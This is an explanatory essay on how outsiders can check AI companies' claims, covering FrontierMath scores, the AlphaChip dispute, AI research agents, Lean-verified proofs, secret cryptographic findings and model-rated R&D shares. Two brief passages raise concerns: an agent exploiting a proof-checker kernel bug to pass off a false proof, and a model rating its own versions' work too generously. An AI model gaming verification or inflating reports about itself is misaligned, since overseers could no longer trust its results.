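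The most direct evidence of a difference concerns the model itself. BusinessGhana's *OpenAI's o3 AI model scores lower* quotes the ARC Prize Foundation, which had tested a pre-release o3 on a different benchmark. The foundation called the public o3 "a different model" and said every released compute setting was smaller than the version it had tested. Wenda Zhou of OpenAI said the company had optimised the released o3 for speed and everyday use, so benchmark scores might differ.

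Some simple arithmetic limits how much the other explanations can do. A score of 25.2% on 180 problems is about 45 correct answers, and 10% of 290 is 29. The standard error of the difference between two such scores is

√(0.252 × 0.748 / 180 + 0.10 × 0.90 / 290) ≈ 0.037,

or 3.7 percentage points. The observed gap of about 15 points is four times as large, so luck is a poor explanation. The change of problems cannot explain everything either, provided that the larger set includes the smaller one. A model that solved 45 of the original 180 would score at least 45/290, or 15.5%, even if it failed on every added problem. The model, the compute or the scaffold must account for the rest, and nobody outside OpenAI can separate their effects without the December model.

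Epoch AI's test shows that the version of o3 that people could use would not solve a quarter of the problems, but it doesn't show that OpenAI misreported the December score. OpenAI said at the time that it had used a lot of compute per question, and its published results included a lower figure that matches Epoch AI's.

### Who could see the problems

OpenAI had also paid for the benchmark, but this became public only on the day it announced o3's score. According to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, OpenAI commissioned and owns 300 problems and has access to them and their solutions, except for a holdout set. Epoch AI remained free to test any model and publish the results. It admitted that it had not been clear enough about the arrangement, which had raised concerns among contributing mathematicians and the public.

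A company could train a model on the answers, though Epoch AI said that OpenAI had verbally agreed not to. The April test cannot show whether OpenAI did so, because a model trained on the answers could still score 10% or 25%, depending on its other abilities. Comparing scores on the holdout problems with scores on the rest would be more informative. A model that had learned the answers should do noticeably better on the problems whose solutions OpenAI had, although a harder holdout set could produce the same gap.

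Secrecy also makes an accurate score hard to interpret. *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results*, a post on the benchmark, describes a hypothetical jump from 30% to 60%. Readers who cannot see the problems could not tell whether the new model had begun to reason like a researcher or had solved more of the problems that turned out to be unexpectedly simple.

Newer OpenAI models already outperformed o3 when Epoch AI published its test, as Crouse pointed out. By December 2025, OpenAI was reporting about 40% for GPT-5.2, and later models are stronger still. This progress shows that a score of 25% was soon within reach, but not what the o3 of December 2024 scored.

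### Laying out a chip

The dispute over Google's AlphaChip has gone on for much longer, and each side has accused the other of withholding the data needed to repeat its results. It concerns a stage of chip design called macro placement. A chip contains large components called macros, many of them memory blocks, and up to millions of much smaller standard cells. Designers have to place the macros so that the rest fits and the wires between components stay short.

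A quick way to estimate the wiring is to draw the smallest rectangle around each set of points that must be connected, and take half its perimeter:

(largest *x* − smallest *x*) + (largest *y* − smallest *y*).

Adding this up over all the connections gives the half-perimeter wirelength of the layout. Besides short wiring, designers care about power and whether signals arrive in time, but they cannot measure either accurately until software has placed the standard cells and routed the wires.

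Mirhoseini, Goldie and colleagues (2021), in *A graph placement methodology for fast chip design*, published in *Nature*, used reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and error to earn a higher reward. The program places the macros one at a time on a grid. A second algorithm then places clusters of standard cells, and the program receives a reward equal to the negative of a "proxy cost". In the weighting that later comparisons use, this is

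proxy cost = wirelength + 0.5 × density + 0.5 × congestion.

Before the program works on a new chip block, it is trained on other blocks, a step called pretraining. The team pretrained it on 20 blocks for 48 hours. They reported that it then needed less than six hours to produce layouts at least as good as those of human experts on all key measures.

They tested it on five blocks of the TPU, Google's AI chip, and compared it with human designers, the academic placement program RePlAce, and simulated annealing. Simulated annealing, a technique from the 1980s, changes a layout at random and sometimes accepts a change for the worse so that it does not get stuck on a mediocre solution.

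Google did not publish the TPU blocks. It released code in January 2022, seven months after the article, with two important functions included only as compiled programs that outsiders could run but not read.

### The re-implementation and Markov's critique

Cheng, Kahng and colleagues at the University of California, San Diego, rebuilt the missing functions and wrote their own version of simulated annealing. They then tested Google's code on public chip designs in *Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement* (2023). Simulated annealing, human designers and a commercial program from Cadence all produced better layouts than Google's method. Patrick Madden of Binghamton University used the San Diego results to compare methods on 18 designs. He reports in *Updates Spark Uproar*, published in Communications of the ACM, that Google's method needed 35% more wiring than RePlAce on average,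 and simulated annealing needed 17% more.

Igor Markov, a chip-design expert, combined these results with an unpublished study by a second team at Google. He posted his critique as a preprint, *The False Dawn* (Markov, 2023), and a later version appeared in *Communications of the ACM* as *Reevaluating Google's Reinforcement Learning for IC Macro Placement*. His strongest point was that the two groups reached the same conclusion with different code and different test designs. The second team had access to TPU blocks and Google's internal code, gave annealing and reinforcement learning equal compute, and still found that a well-designed version of annealing usually did better. It also found that pretraining helped little, if at all.

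Markov's other criticisms concern what the *Nature* article left out:

- It gave results for only five blocks, without stating how many macros each contained or what shapes they had.
- It reported better signal timing, although the proxy cost does not include timing.
- It did not disclose that a commercial tool had supplied initial positions for the components, which the code then used to group the standard cells.

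The last omission seemed serious because Cheng and colleagues found that these positions shortened the final wiring by up to 10%. In *That Chip Has Sailed*, Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean (2024) replied that they had removed the step and seen no loss of quality on a TPU block. Cheng and colleagues later repeated their experiment with newer code and a different version of the design, and no longer found the benefit.

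### Google's reply

*That Chip Has Sailed* mainly argues that Cheng and colleagues tested a different method. They skipped pretraining, although the method is designed to learn from earlier chips. Goldie and colleagues compare this to judging AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go program, by a version that had never seen a game of Go. In the *Nature* experiments on Ariane, a public processor design, the method took 48 hours without pretraining to approach the results it reached in six hours with pretraining.

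They also objected that the San Diego group had used less compute, stopped training too early and tested older kinds of chip. The table compares the original set-up with the one they criticised and with that of a later San Diego study, which tried to address the objections. A collector is a process that tries out layouts and records the results for the program to learn from. The sizes in nanometres refer to generations of manufacturing technology, and smaller sizes are newer.

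| | *Nature*, 2021 | San Diego, 2023 | San Diego, updated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 20 TPU blocks | None | Google's model, pretrained on 20 TPU blocks |
| Collectors | 512 | 26 | 256 |
| GPUs | 16 | 8 | 8 |
| Technology | 7 nm or below | 45 and 12 nm | 45, 12 and 7 nm |
| Tested on TPU blocks | Yes | No | No |

The objection about pretraining is a good one, but Google was partly responsible for the omission. In its instructions for the public code, Google wrote that training from scratch gave results "comparable or better" than those in the article, and in June 2023 the instructions still included a statement that Google could not share the pretrained model. Goldie and colleagues rightly answer that anyone could have pretrained the program by running it on several designs, but outsiders could not have reproduced the same pretraining because they did not have the 20 TPU blocks.

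Google's strongest evidence that the method is useful comes from its own chips. Goldie and colleagues report that engineers used 10, 15 and then 25 AlphaChip layouts in three successive generations of TPU. Markov suggested that Google might use an inferior method on unimportant blocks to support its own research. Goldie and colleagues call this absurd, since the TPU is a multibillion-dollar project. Their reply is persuasive, but repeated use shows only that engineers found the layouts good enough, not that annealing or a commercial program would have done worse.

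A comparison inside Google in May 2020 did address that question. Engineers ranked layouts for 20 TPU blocks without knowing which method had produced them. AlphaChip beat one leading commercial program on 13 blocks and lost on 4. It beat another on 15 and lost on 1. The rest were ties. But software licences prohibit Google from publishing the details, so nobody else can check the comparison.

Both sides had a stake in the dispute. Goldie and colleagues were defending their own work. They point out that Markov had co-written the unpublished Google study without disclosing it in his critique, and that he worked for Synopsys, which sells competing software. An internal Google committee had also decided that the study's experiments did not support its conclusions. Andrew Kahng, the senior San Diego author, had helped create RePlAce, one of the methods Google claimed to have beaten.

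### What *Nature* decided

In September 2023 *Nature* attached a note to the article warning that its performance claims were in question and that the editors were investigating. Kahng retracted a favourable commentary he had written for the journal in 2021. According to Goldie and colleagues, the investigation ended in April 2024, when an editor told them that there was "little that actually needs correcting". That September the journal removed its note and published an addendum by the original team. Google also released a pretrained version of the program and named the method AlphaChip.

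*Nature* decided that the article could stand. Data Center Dynamics' *Google DeepMind publishes paper refuting criticism of AI chip design platform AlphaChip* quotes Google as saying that the journal had found entirely in its favour, and Markov as saying that none of the major concerns had been addressed. The decision did not supply a test on public designs, which critics had requested for years. When *Communications of the ACM* asked Google for benchmark results that autumn, the company provided none.

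Markov's article also repeats a former Google engineer's allegations of fraud, which he made in a lawsuit after the company dismissed him. Goldie and colleagues deny them, and cite a court declaration that the engineer had told an investigator he had no evidence for his suspicion. The comparison between AlphaChip and other methods does not depend on these allegations.

### The test repeated with pretraining

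Google's release of the pretrained program allowed the San Diego group to run a fairer test. They reported it in *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement*, which a peer-reviewed journal accepted in December 2025. They started from the pretrained program, used about ten times as many collectors as before, and trained for twice the recommended time.

The San Diego group first ran AlphaChip on a version of Ariane, the only block that Google had made public in 7 nm technology. Google had published a proxy cost of 0.787 for this block, and lower is better. The group got 0.772 from scratch and 0.761 with pretraining. These figures are the best evidence that the group was running the program properly, since a faulty set-up would be very unlikely to beat Google's result.

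They then compared AlphaChip with other methods on the same block and on versions two and four times as large. The wirelengths are half-perimeter estimates made after software placed the standard cells.

| Macros in block | AlphaChip, pretrained | Simulated annealing | Cadence | AlphaChip run time | Annealing run time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 133 | 0.94 m | 0.80 m | 0.75 m | 55 hours | 11 hours |
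| 266 | 1.88 m | 1.62 m | 1.51 m | 86 hours | 7 hours |
| 532 | 3.89 m | 3.42 m | 3.05 m | 189 hours | 10 hours |

AlphaChip's layouts needed 14–17% more wire than annealing's. The Cadence program produced the shortest wiring and took less than five minutes on every block. Annealing's proxy cost was also lower than AlphaChip's, but only by 1–2%. Repeated runs on a similar block varied by about 1%, so the difference in proxy cost would be weak evidence by itself.

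The evidence for a difference in wire length is much stronger. For another 7 nm version of Ariane, Cheng and colleagues trained the program from scratch nine times and ran annealing ten times, this time measuring the wires after routing. The program's layouts averaged 1.008 m of wire and annealing's averaged 0.898 m, with standard deviations of 0.015 m and 0.005 m. Pretraining did not shorten the wiring on this block. The pretrained program's layout had 1.015 m of wire, well within the range of the nine runs without pretraining.

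Some results favour Google. AlphaChip failed completely on the block with 532 macros without pretraining but succeeded with it, so leaving out pretraining in 2023 could have mattered. On three public designs, each tested in three technologies, AlphaChip did better than annealing on total timing violations in about half of the cases, though timing varied greatly between runs. But human designers usually beat AlphaChip on the two larger designs.

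Cheng and colleagues list Google's objections in a table and mark the remaining gap for each as "None". This is a slight overstatement, because they still used eight GPUs to the *Nature* team's 16, and half as many collectors. They argue that eight GPUs are enough and that extra collectors only save time, and cite a follow-up study by Google researchers. Goldie and colleagues cite the same study as evidence that more GPUs improve the layouts. The study's largest experiment on this point used eight GPUs, so it cannot show whether 16 would do better.

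In its updated study, the San Diego group also left DREAMPlace out of its main comparison. Google now recommends this program, which comes from outside the company, for placing the standard cells, but the group kept the older algorithm because it wanted to test the *Nature* method. The results therefore apply to that method, and not necessarily to everything Google now calls AlphaChip.

Two runs with the same settings, machine and random seed could also end differently. In one example, the first run succeeded and the second never learned. Because a single failed replication of such a method proves little, the group repeated failed runs before counting them as failures.

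### Where the AlphaChip dispute stands

As of 2026, the *Nature* article has not been retracted and carries an addendum, and the final version of the updated critique has been published. Cheng and colleagues knew of no successful outside reproduction of the article's claims as of November 2025. Google instead cites other companies' use of AlphaChip. MediaTek, a Taiwanese chipmaker, announced in 2024 that it had extended AlphaChip for its own designs.

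There is now strong evidence that the *Nature* method is no better than annealing or commercial software on public designs, and the updated study has answered most of Google's objections. It is still unclear whether the method outperformed the alternatives on the TPU blocks in 2020. Outsiders would need the five test blocks, the 20 pretraining blocks and the version of annealing that Google used as its baseline to find out.

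The critics' first study also has gaps. Goldie and colleagues say they had asked more than ten times since February 2024 for the circuit descriptions behind the 45 nm results without receiving them. The 12 nm designs are proprietary. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can regenerate the exact grouped circuits from 2023, because the program that grouped the standard cells gave a different result each time. They have since fixed the program and published the code and data for the updated study.

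XSL's critics could check Courtois and Pieprzyk's estimate using only published papers. AlphaChip does not meet the first of the five conditions that made the XSL recount decisive, which is a public and complete specification. Google could fix this by releasing the old TPU blocks or by publishing its own results on the public designs.

### Can AI agents do AI research?

Companies now make claims about how much AI contributes to their own research, and outsiders find these claims even harder to test. In July 2026 OpenAI advertised that its model GPT-5.6 Sol had helped with the later training of a smaller model and saved researchers several weeks. Outsiders can't repeat that work, so they have to test something similar.

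Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, used a method they call a shadow evaluation. They found two research papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but not yet made public. For each one, they gave an AI agent the central question, without the methods or findings, and had it write its own paper. The researchers who wrote the original then graded the agent's paper as they would a conference submission.

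One question was about the personas language models adopt and how to control them. The other was how to detect that the data given to a certain kind of model no longer resemble its training data. The agent was Claude Opus 4.8 running in the general-purpose scaffold OpenClaw. For each question, it had six days, $3,000 for its own running costs, and further credits for GPU experiments. Kirgis and colleagues could not test Anthropic's strongest model at the time, Claude Fable 5, because Anthropic had deliberately limited its abilities in advanced AI research. Testing the limited version would have raised the o3 problem again, since the score might have understated the underlying model's capability.

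The authors rejected both papers, giving the one on personas a 2 and the one on changing data a 1 on a scale from 1 to 6. They thought the agents' first ideas were reasonable and similar to their own. The agents did all the engineering without help, searched the literature, repaired faulty GPU set-ups and ran hundreds of experiments. But they tested their best ideas on small or artificial data sets, gave them up within hours, and then wrote long papers about negative results. The agent working on personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Both agents finished with more than half of their $3,000 unspent.

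The obvious weakness of this design is that the graders knew an AI had written the papers, and they had spent months on their own answers, which could make any other approach look worse to them. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that some of the team were already known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself rapidly. But AI reviewers that the agents consulted raised many of the same objections. One said that testing six hand-designed statistics could not establish a general negative result, which was also the human grader's main complaint.

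Several other differences limit what the rejections show. A bug in OpenClaw forced the agents to restart their sessions 14 times in one run and five in the other, and they lost some of what they had worked out each time. To check whether the scaffold was the cause, the researchers gave the second question to GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own scaffold, Codex. It made many of the same mistakes, although it used up its budget in two days, while the earlier agents had left most of theirs unspent. The original authors had far longer than six days, and nobody tested how a skilled researcher would have done with the same question and deadline.

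The rejections are good evidence that these agents could not turn an open question into a publishable paper by themselves in mid-2026. They don't refute OpenAI's claim about GPT-5.6 Sol, which was about help with a defined job inside the company. The agents' success with the engineering makes such help plausible. To check how much time the model saved, outsiders would need to know what OpenAI's researchers asked it to do, how much they corrected, and how long the work would have taken without it. Kirgis and colleagues point out that the model's 81-page system card, OpenAI's published account of its abilities and risks, does not mention the work.

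## Proofs anyone can check and methods kept secret

Nobody outside OpenAI can repeat the work that GPT-5.6 Sol did for the company's researchers. But when an AI system proves a theorem, the proof is enough to show that the theorem is true. Such a proof is a certificate, an object that lets people confirm a result without redoing the search that found it. A company can publish a certificate, or it can announce a discovery but keep the method secret, which leaves outsiders nothing to recompute. AI companies did both in the last three months of 2026.

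Some certificates fit on one line. In the 18th century Leonhard Euler conjectured that a fifth power is never the sum of fewer than five positive fifth powers. L. J. Lander and T. R. Parkin published a counterexample in 1966:

27^5 + 84^5 + 110^5 + 133^5 = 144^5.

Euler conjectured that at least five fifth powers of positive integers are needed to sum to another fifth power. Lander and Parkin disproved this with the equation 27⁵ + 84⁵ + 110⁵ + 133⁵ = 144⁵. Anyone can confirm with pencil and paper that both sides equal 61,917,364,224. They found the equation by computer, but it doesn't show how long the search took, because it would be the same if they had guessed it.

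### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions to or partial progress on 372 open problems. The company had given the model about 4,000 problems, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026). The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz adds in *New Math from OpenAI* (October 2026) that most of them came with a single prompt.

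By OpenAI's account, the model fully solved 63% of the 372 problems and solved special cases of another 27% (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, *On mass-produced math*, 2026).

| | Problems | Share of those attempted |
|---|---|---|
| Given to the model | About 4,000 | 100% |
| Solved or advanced | 372 | 9% |
| Fully solved | About 234 | 6% |
| Solved in special cases | About 100 | 2.5% |

OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) traces the withdrawals to one sign error, which invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two depended on. None of the three came with a proof that a computer could check. OpenAI's notes to the collection, quoted in *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), had warned readers that "some of the unformalized results could have issues."

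### What a proof checker confirms

About 45% of the papers came with code in Lean, a programming language for mathematical proofs, according to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about Lean in mathematics. A Lean proof spells out every step of the argument, and a small program called the kernel checks whether each step follows from the earlier ones by fixed rules. The result doesn't depend on who or what wrote the proof, and the kernel would reject an argument containing a sign error like the one in the withdrawn papers.

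The kernel confirms only that the proof establishes the formal Lean statement. A person still has to confirm that this statement means the same as the theorem in the paper. Fermat's Last Theorem, for example, states that *a*^*n* + *b*^*n* = *c*^*n* has no solution in positive whole numbers when *n* is 3 or more. The post on Xena gives a two-line Lean version that looks right but is false, because Lean counts 0 as a natural number and 0^3 + 0^3 = 0^3. Lean accepts those lines as a meaningful statement but would reject any attempted proof.

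That mistake makes the theorem unprovable, so someone would soon notice it. A mistake that makes a theorem too easy to prove is more dangerous. If someone accidentally adds a condition that no number satisfies, the statement becomes true only because it applies to no numbers, and Lean will accept a proof of it. An author can also declare unproved assumptions as axioms, so a reader should have Lean list the axioms a proof uses.

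How much there is to read depends on the subject:

| Formal statement | What a reader has to check |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's theorem on the Riemann zeta function | Nine lines, using a standard definition |
| The classification of finite simple groups | About 5,600 lines of definitions |
| The Hodge conjecture, stated without a proof | More than 10,000 lines |

The theorem in the top row rules out zeros of the zeta function in part of the region where the Riemann hypothesis forbids them. It is short because Mathlib, a library that human experts have checked, already defines the function. The classification lists the basic building blocks of finite symmetry groups. The company Axiom announced a formal proof of it, but many of the definitions come from a library written by AI. Xena says that by far the best evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's code proves it. This is reasonable,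 since a wrong entry in the list would probably make the theorem false.

Of the 290 OpenAI theorems with Lean code, about 252 have code that states the paper's main theorem. The other 38 or so do not, and OpenAI never claimed that they did. One of those papers proves Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a problem in algebra open since 1960, but the headline theorem in its Lean code is a corollary from the same paper. A label such as "formalised in Lean" therefore needs to be checked against the code. In mid-November many of the statements had not yet been checked systematically, but the post gives no reason to expect failures.

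Checking a proof may also require a large computer. Anthropic's formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem was 13 million lines long, and when the blogger behind Xena tried to check it, the computer ran out of memory. Anthropic then provided temporary access to a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory, and the code compiled there. Anyone who can rent a similar machine can repeat the test without Anthropic's help.

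### Checking the checker

The kernel is a program and can have bugs. AI models found several in 2026, and *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) describes how Lean's developers responded. De Moura, who created Lean, recommends rechecking important proofs with other kernels written by different people. To be accepted, a false proof would then have to exploit a flaw in every kernel. Lean now includes four additional kernels for this purpose.

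One of these, con-leche, comes with a proof of its own consistency, which rules out programming mistakes in its checking procedure. Claude wrote both the kernel and the proof under close supervision by Joachim Breitner. The proof still assumes that ordinary set theory is consistent, and Lean's official kernel checked the proof, so the argument is slightly circular. Bugs could also remain in the software that compiles and runs con-leche, so Breitner used AI to translate the kernel into another programming language, Rust. The same bug is unlikely to occur in both systems.

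Breitner (2026) recounts in *Riemann con leche* how people turned to con-leche in November, when Alpöge published an AI-written Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Breitner had heard worries that an AI agent might exploit a kernel bug instead of finding a real proof, but had not seen any agent try this without being asked to.

### What a proof leaves out

A correct proof does not show how much computation the model needed. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* reports that each result took, on average, the equivalent of roughly three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro. Leech and colleagues convert this into very roughly $100 to $1,000. An outsider can't be much more precise because an hour of ChatGPT Pro is such a vague unit.

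The average also excludes the problems on which the model made no progress. If the model spent three hours on each of the 4,000 problems, it used 12,000 hours, or about 32 hours for each problem solved or advanced. The true figure could be higher or lower, depending on how long the model spent on problems it could not solve. The zeta function theorem may have taken much longer, since OpenAI did not obtain it by its standard procedure.

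A proof also does not measure how hard the problem was. Mathematicians usually judge difficulty by how long a problem has been open and who has tried to solve it, but some problems stay open because few people work on them. The success rate is no better a guide, because it depends on which problems someone chose to include. Leech and colleagues contrast the 9% in October with a rate of 45% from an earlier OpenAI announcement, but the drop does not mean that the model got worse.

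A week before the release, an advisory group on mathematics and AI asked companies to publish this kind of information. In AGMAI's *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026), which draws on more than 600 replies from mathematicians, the group also asked companies to stop testing advanced problems on models that other researchers cannot use. OpenAI consulted the group and followed some of its recommendations:

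| What the group asked for | What OpenAI published |
|---|---|
| Name of the model | "Internal frontier model" |
| Prompts for each result | Prompts for ten results |
| Summary of the model's reasoning for each result | Ten summaries |
| Time and estimated cost for each result | An average, in hours of ChatGPT Pro |
| Number of comparable problems that the model failed to solve | About 4,000 attempted in total |
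| Formal proofs as far as possible | Lean code for about 45% of papers |

(The figure for prompts comes from Leech and colleagues.)

The day after the release, the critic Gary Marcus complained that outsiders know nothing about the system's design, training or failure rate (Marcus 2026, *Complementary remarks from Gary Marcus and Terence Tao*). He is right about the design and training, but OpenAI did disclose how many problems it had tried. Marcus also argues that the system could be either a step towards general intelligence or a clever use of Lean with no value outside mathematics. The proofs can't show which it is, because they would be equally correct either way.

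The amount of human work is also uncertain. Dent (2026), in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, reports that OpenAI publicly said most of the results came from one prompt to one AI agent. This suggests that people helped little during the search itself, but it leaves out the work of choosing and wording thousands of problems and of sorting and editing the answers.

Outsiders could test the single-prompt claim if OpenAI released the model, which it says it is working to do. But they would need to make sure the model had not since learned the solutions from the published manuscripts. They could avoid this problem by using new problems of similar difficulty, but then they would have to show that the difficulty was similar.

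### Attacks that outsiders can test

Cryptographic discoveries do not always come with evidence as easy to check as a formal proof. In July 2026 Anthropic published two attacks that its researchers had found using the model Claude Mythos Preview, one on HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, and one on a version of AES with fewer rounds (*Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude*, 2026). Neither affected any system in use.

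Cryptography Engineering's *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026) explains that the attack on HAWK takes only a few hours against a weakened version of the scheme. Anthropic can share the code, and anyone can run it to see whether it recovers keys and forges signatures. If it does, that confirms the attack on the weakened version, even for someone who doubts the reasoning behind it.

The AES result is harder to check because it makes an attack faster without making it practical. Cryptographers faced the same difficulty with XSL. Experts can examine the method if it is published. A Lean proof could also help, but they would still need to check that its formal statement correctly describes the attack and the resources it requires.

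### The statement of 5 December 2026

Anthropic and OpenAI took the opposite course with the weaknesses they announced in December. They describe the weaknesses as mathematical, meaning a software update that corrects a programming mistake would not remove them.

The companies say the findings do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards, which include ML-KEM, and are unrelated to Anthropic's recent papers on lattices, the mathematical structures behind several of those standards. They have not named the affected algorithms, and they are withholding their methods and the exact dates of discovery. They also do not say whether they found the same weaknesses. If they did, by different methods, each discovery would support the other.

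The US government had already announced the discoveries on 2 December, in two texts that seemed to disagree. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) compares them. Three federal bodies, including the National Security Agency (NSA), jointly found no immediate and widespread threat. In its own notice, the NSA called the discoveries "a significant threat to cryptographic systems protecting sensitive information". Both can be true, since some information has to stay secret for decades and an attacker can record it today to decrypt later. But without the work factor, readers could not tell whether the agencies meant this.

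*The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes a week of conflicting warnings, after which officials and the companies coordinated their statements to calm people. The companies had not disclosed whether the findings affected the mathematics that bitcoin uses, but bitcoin rose about 3% on the day of the joint statement before losing the gain by mid-afternoon. News reports on 6 December added no technical details.

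### What official confirmation gives the public

After a briefing from the US government, Britain's cybersecurity agency confirmed that the discovery was new and valid and concerned algorithms in current use. It too saw no immediate threat, The Record reported in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (December 2026). The agency's confirmation is good evidence that the weaknesses exist, because it employs expert cryptographers and has no obvious reason to promote two American AI companies.

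A briefing is weaker evidence of an independent check, because it can range from a short summary to the full method. British cryptographers may have worked through the mathematics and re-derived the result themselves. If they instead relied on their American colleagues' account, the two governments' statements amount to one confirmation.

The companies' plans also support the claim. They had expected to spend several more years moving their systems to post-quantum cryptography, but now intend to finish in the first half of 2027. A hurried migration is expensive and disruptive, so they presumably take the findings seriously.

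For many organisations this is enough to act on. Governments already wanted them to adopt the new standards because of the threat from quantum computers, so the December findings affect when they switch more than whether they do. But organisations that must choose which systems to replace first would benefit from knowing which algorithms are affected.

A published argument would also give the work factor, the memory required and the data an attacker must collect. Without these figures, outsiders cannot tell from the statement which of two readings of "no immediate threat" is closer to the truth. The attacks might be too slow for anyone to run, in which case they are breaks only in the cryptographers' sense. Or they might be practical but known only to people who will not misuse them, in which case the public is safe only until someone else finds the same method.

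Publication would also let critics look for mistakes, as it did with XSL. If Anthropic, OpenAI and the officials they consulted all made the same mistake in December, nobody else can find it.

If an attack is practical, outsiders could generate secret keys and challenge the companies to recover them. Success would prove that the attack works without revealing the method, though it would reveal which algorithm is weak. If nobody can run the attack, the companies could in principle construct a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces others that a statement is true without revealing why. Experts would still have to agree on a formal statement of what the attack achieves, which could be very difficult for a new mathematical method.

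The short-term case for secrecy is strong, because a published method would help attackers immediately, while defenders need months or years to replace their systems. Anthropic and OpenAI add that other labs may make the same discoveries, and that finding weaknesses early gives defenders time. But they also write that cryptographic systems "earn trust by surviving repeated attempts to break them". Users can rely on that record only if they hear about the attempts that succeed. The Rupture Brief warns that such knowledge is becoming the private property of two companies and the officials they consult. Setting a publication date would address much of this concern, but the companies have not done so.

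### A figure rated by the company's own models

Companies also publish figures calculated from internal records. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. The estimate was based on ratings by Anthropic's own models. As with the company's statement about training compute, outsiders lack the data to recompute the figure.

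The published numbers still allow a rough check. Suppose that the raters sort each piece of work into "led by Claude" or "not led by Claude" and sometimes get it wrong. If *x* is the true share, *s* is the fraction of Claude-led work that they recognise, and *f* is the fraction of other work that they wrongly credit to Claude, then the measured share is

*m* = *s* × *x* + *f* × (1 − *x*), so *x* = (*m* − *f*) / (*s* − *f*).

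For a measured share of 26%, different error rates would imply quite different true shares:

| Claude-led work recognised (*s*) | Other work wrongly credited (*f*) | True share (*x*) |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 26% |
| 80% | 1% | 32% |
| 80% | 10% | 23% |
| 90% | 20% | 9% |

The February figure makes the last two rows less likely. Raters who wrongly credited Claude with 10% of other people's work would have reported about 10% in February even if Claude had led nothing. If Anthropic used the same raters and standard in both months, the raters wrongly credited Claude with about 1% or less of other people's work, and 26% is more likely to be too low than too high.

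That reasoning is weaker if the work became harder to classify. In February, most of the work probably had a clear human lead. By August, people and Claude may have shared many more projects, and a generous rater could have credited Claude with most of the doubtful ones. A model used as the rater might also rate work by other versions of itself too generously. The result also depends on what counts as leading and on whether one counts tasks, hours or something else. If Claude led a hundred short bug fixes and a person led one six-month project, Claude would have led most of the tasks, but the person might have led most of the hours.

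### Who could check such figures

An auditor with access to Anthropic's records could test the estimate with fairly little effort. The auditor would draw a random sample of the work, remove the models' ratings and ask independent researchers to classify it by the same definition. With a sample of 400 pieces, a share near 26% would have a margin of error of about 4 percentage points. Comparing the two sets of ratings would show whether the models' ratings were too generous, and on what kinds of work.

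Such auditors may soon exist. On 3 December the White House said that six companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, according to Reuters in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026). The deadline implements the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments the companies signed in September. Minimum standards for internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027, a month after the deadline for hiring auditors.

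An audit of internal controls doesn't have to cover capability claims. An auditor might confirm that a company has a procedure for testing its models without checking whether a published percentage is correct. The companies will also choose and presumably pay their auditors, as they do for financial audits. This works well enough in finance because auditors follow detailed public standards and face penalties for negligence. The value of an AI audit will depend on which records the auditor sees and how much of the report the public can read.

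Specialist evaluators such as METR know more about measuring AI systems, but they need companies' cooperation to test unreleased models or to learn how staff use them. A dispute at OpenAI shows how delicate this cooperation can be. On 9 October 2026 the company announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". The Associated Press gives both sides' accounts in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (October 2026).

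OpenAI said an investigation had found violations of its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The researchers dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the manner of communicating with METR, and replied that talking to METR was part of the job. In a letter, the three wrote that they feared what the company had said about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety.

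Outsiders cannot settle who is right without knowing what the researchers shared and what the policies allowed. A company has good reasons to control such information, since details of an unreleased model can be valuable to competitors and attackers. But evaluators often learn from staff which version of a model they are testing, what settings the company used and which results it left out. Staff who are unsure what they may discuss will probably tell evaluators less, even when the company would not object.
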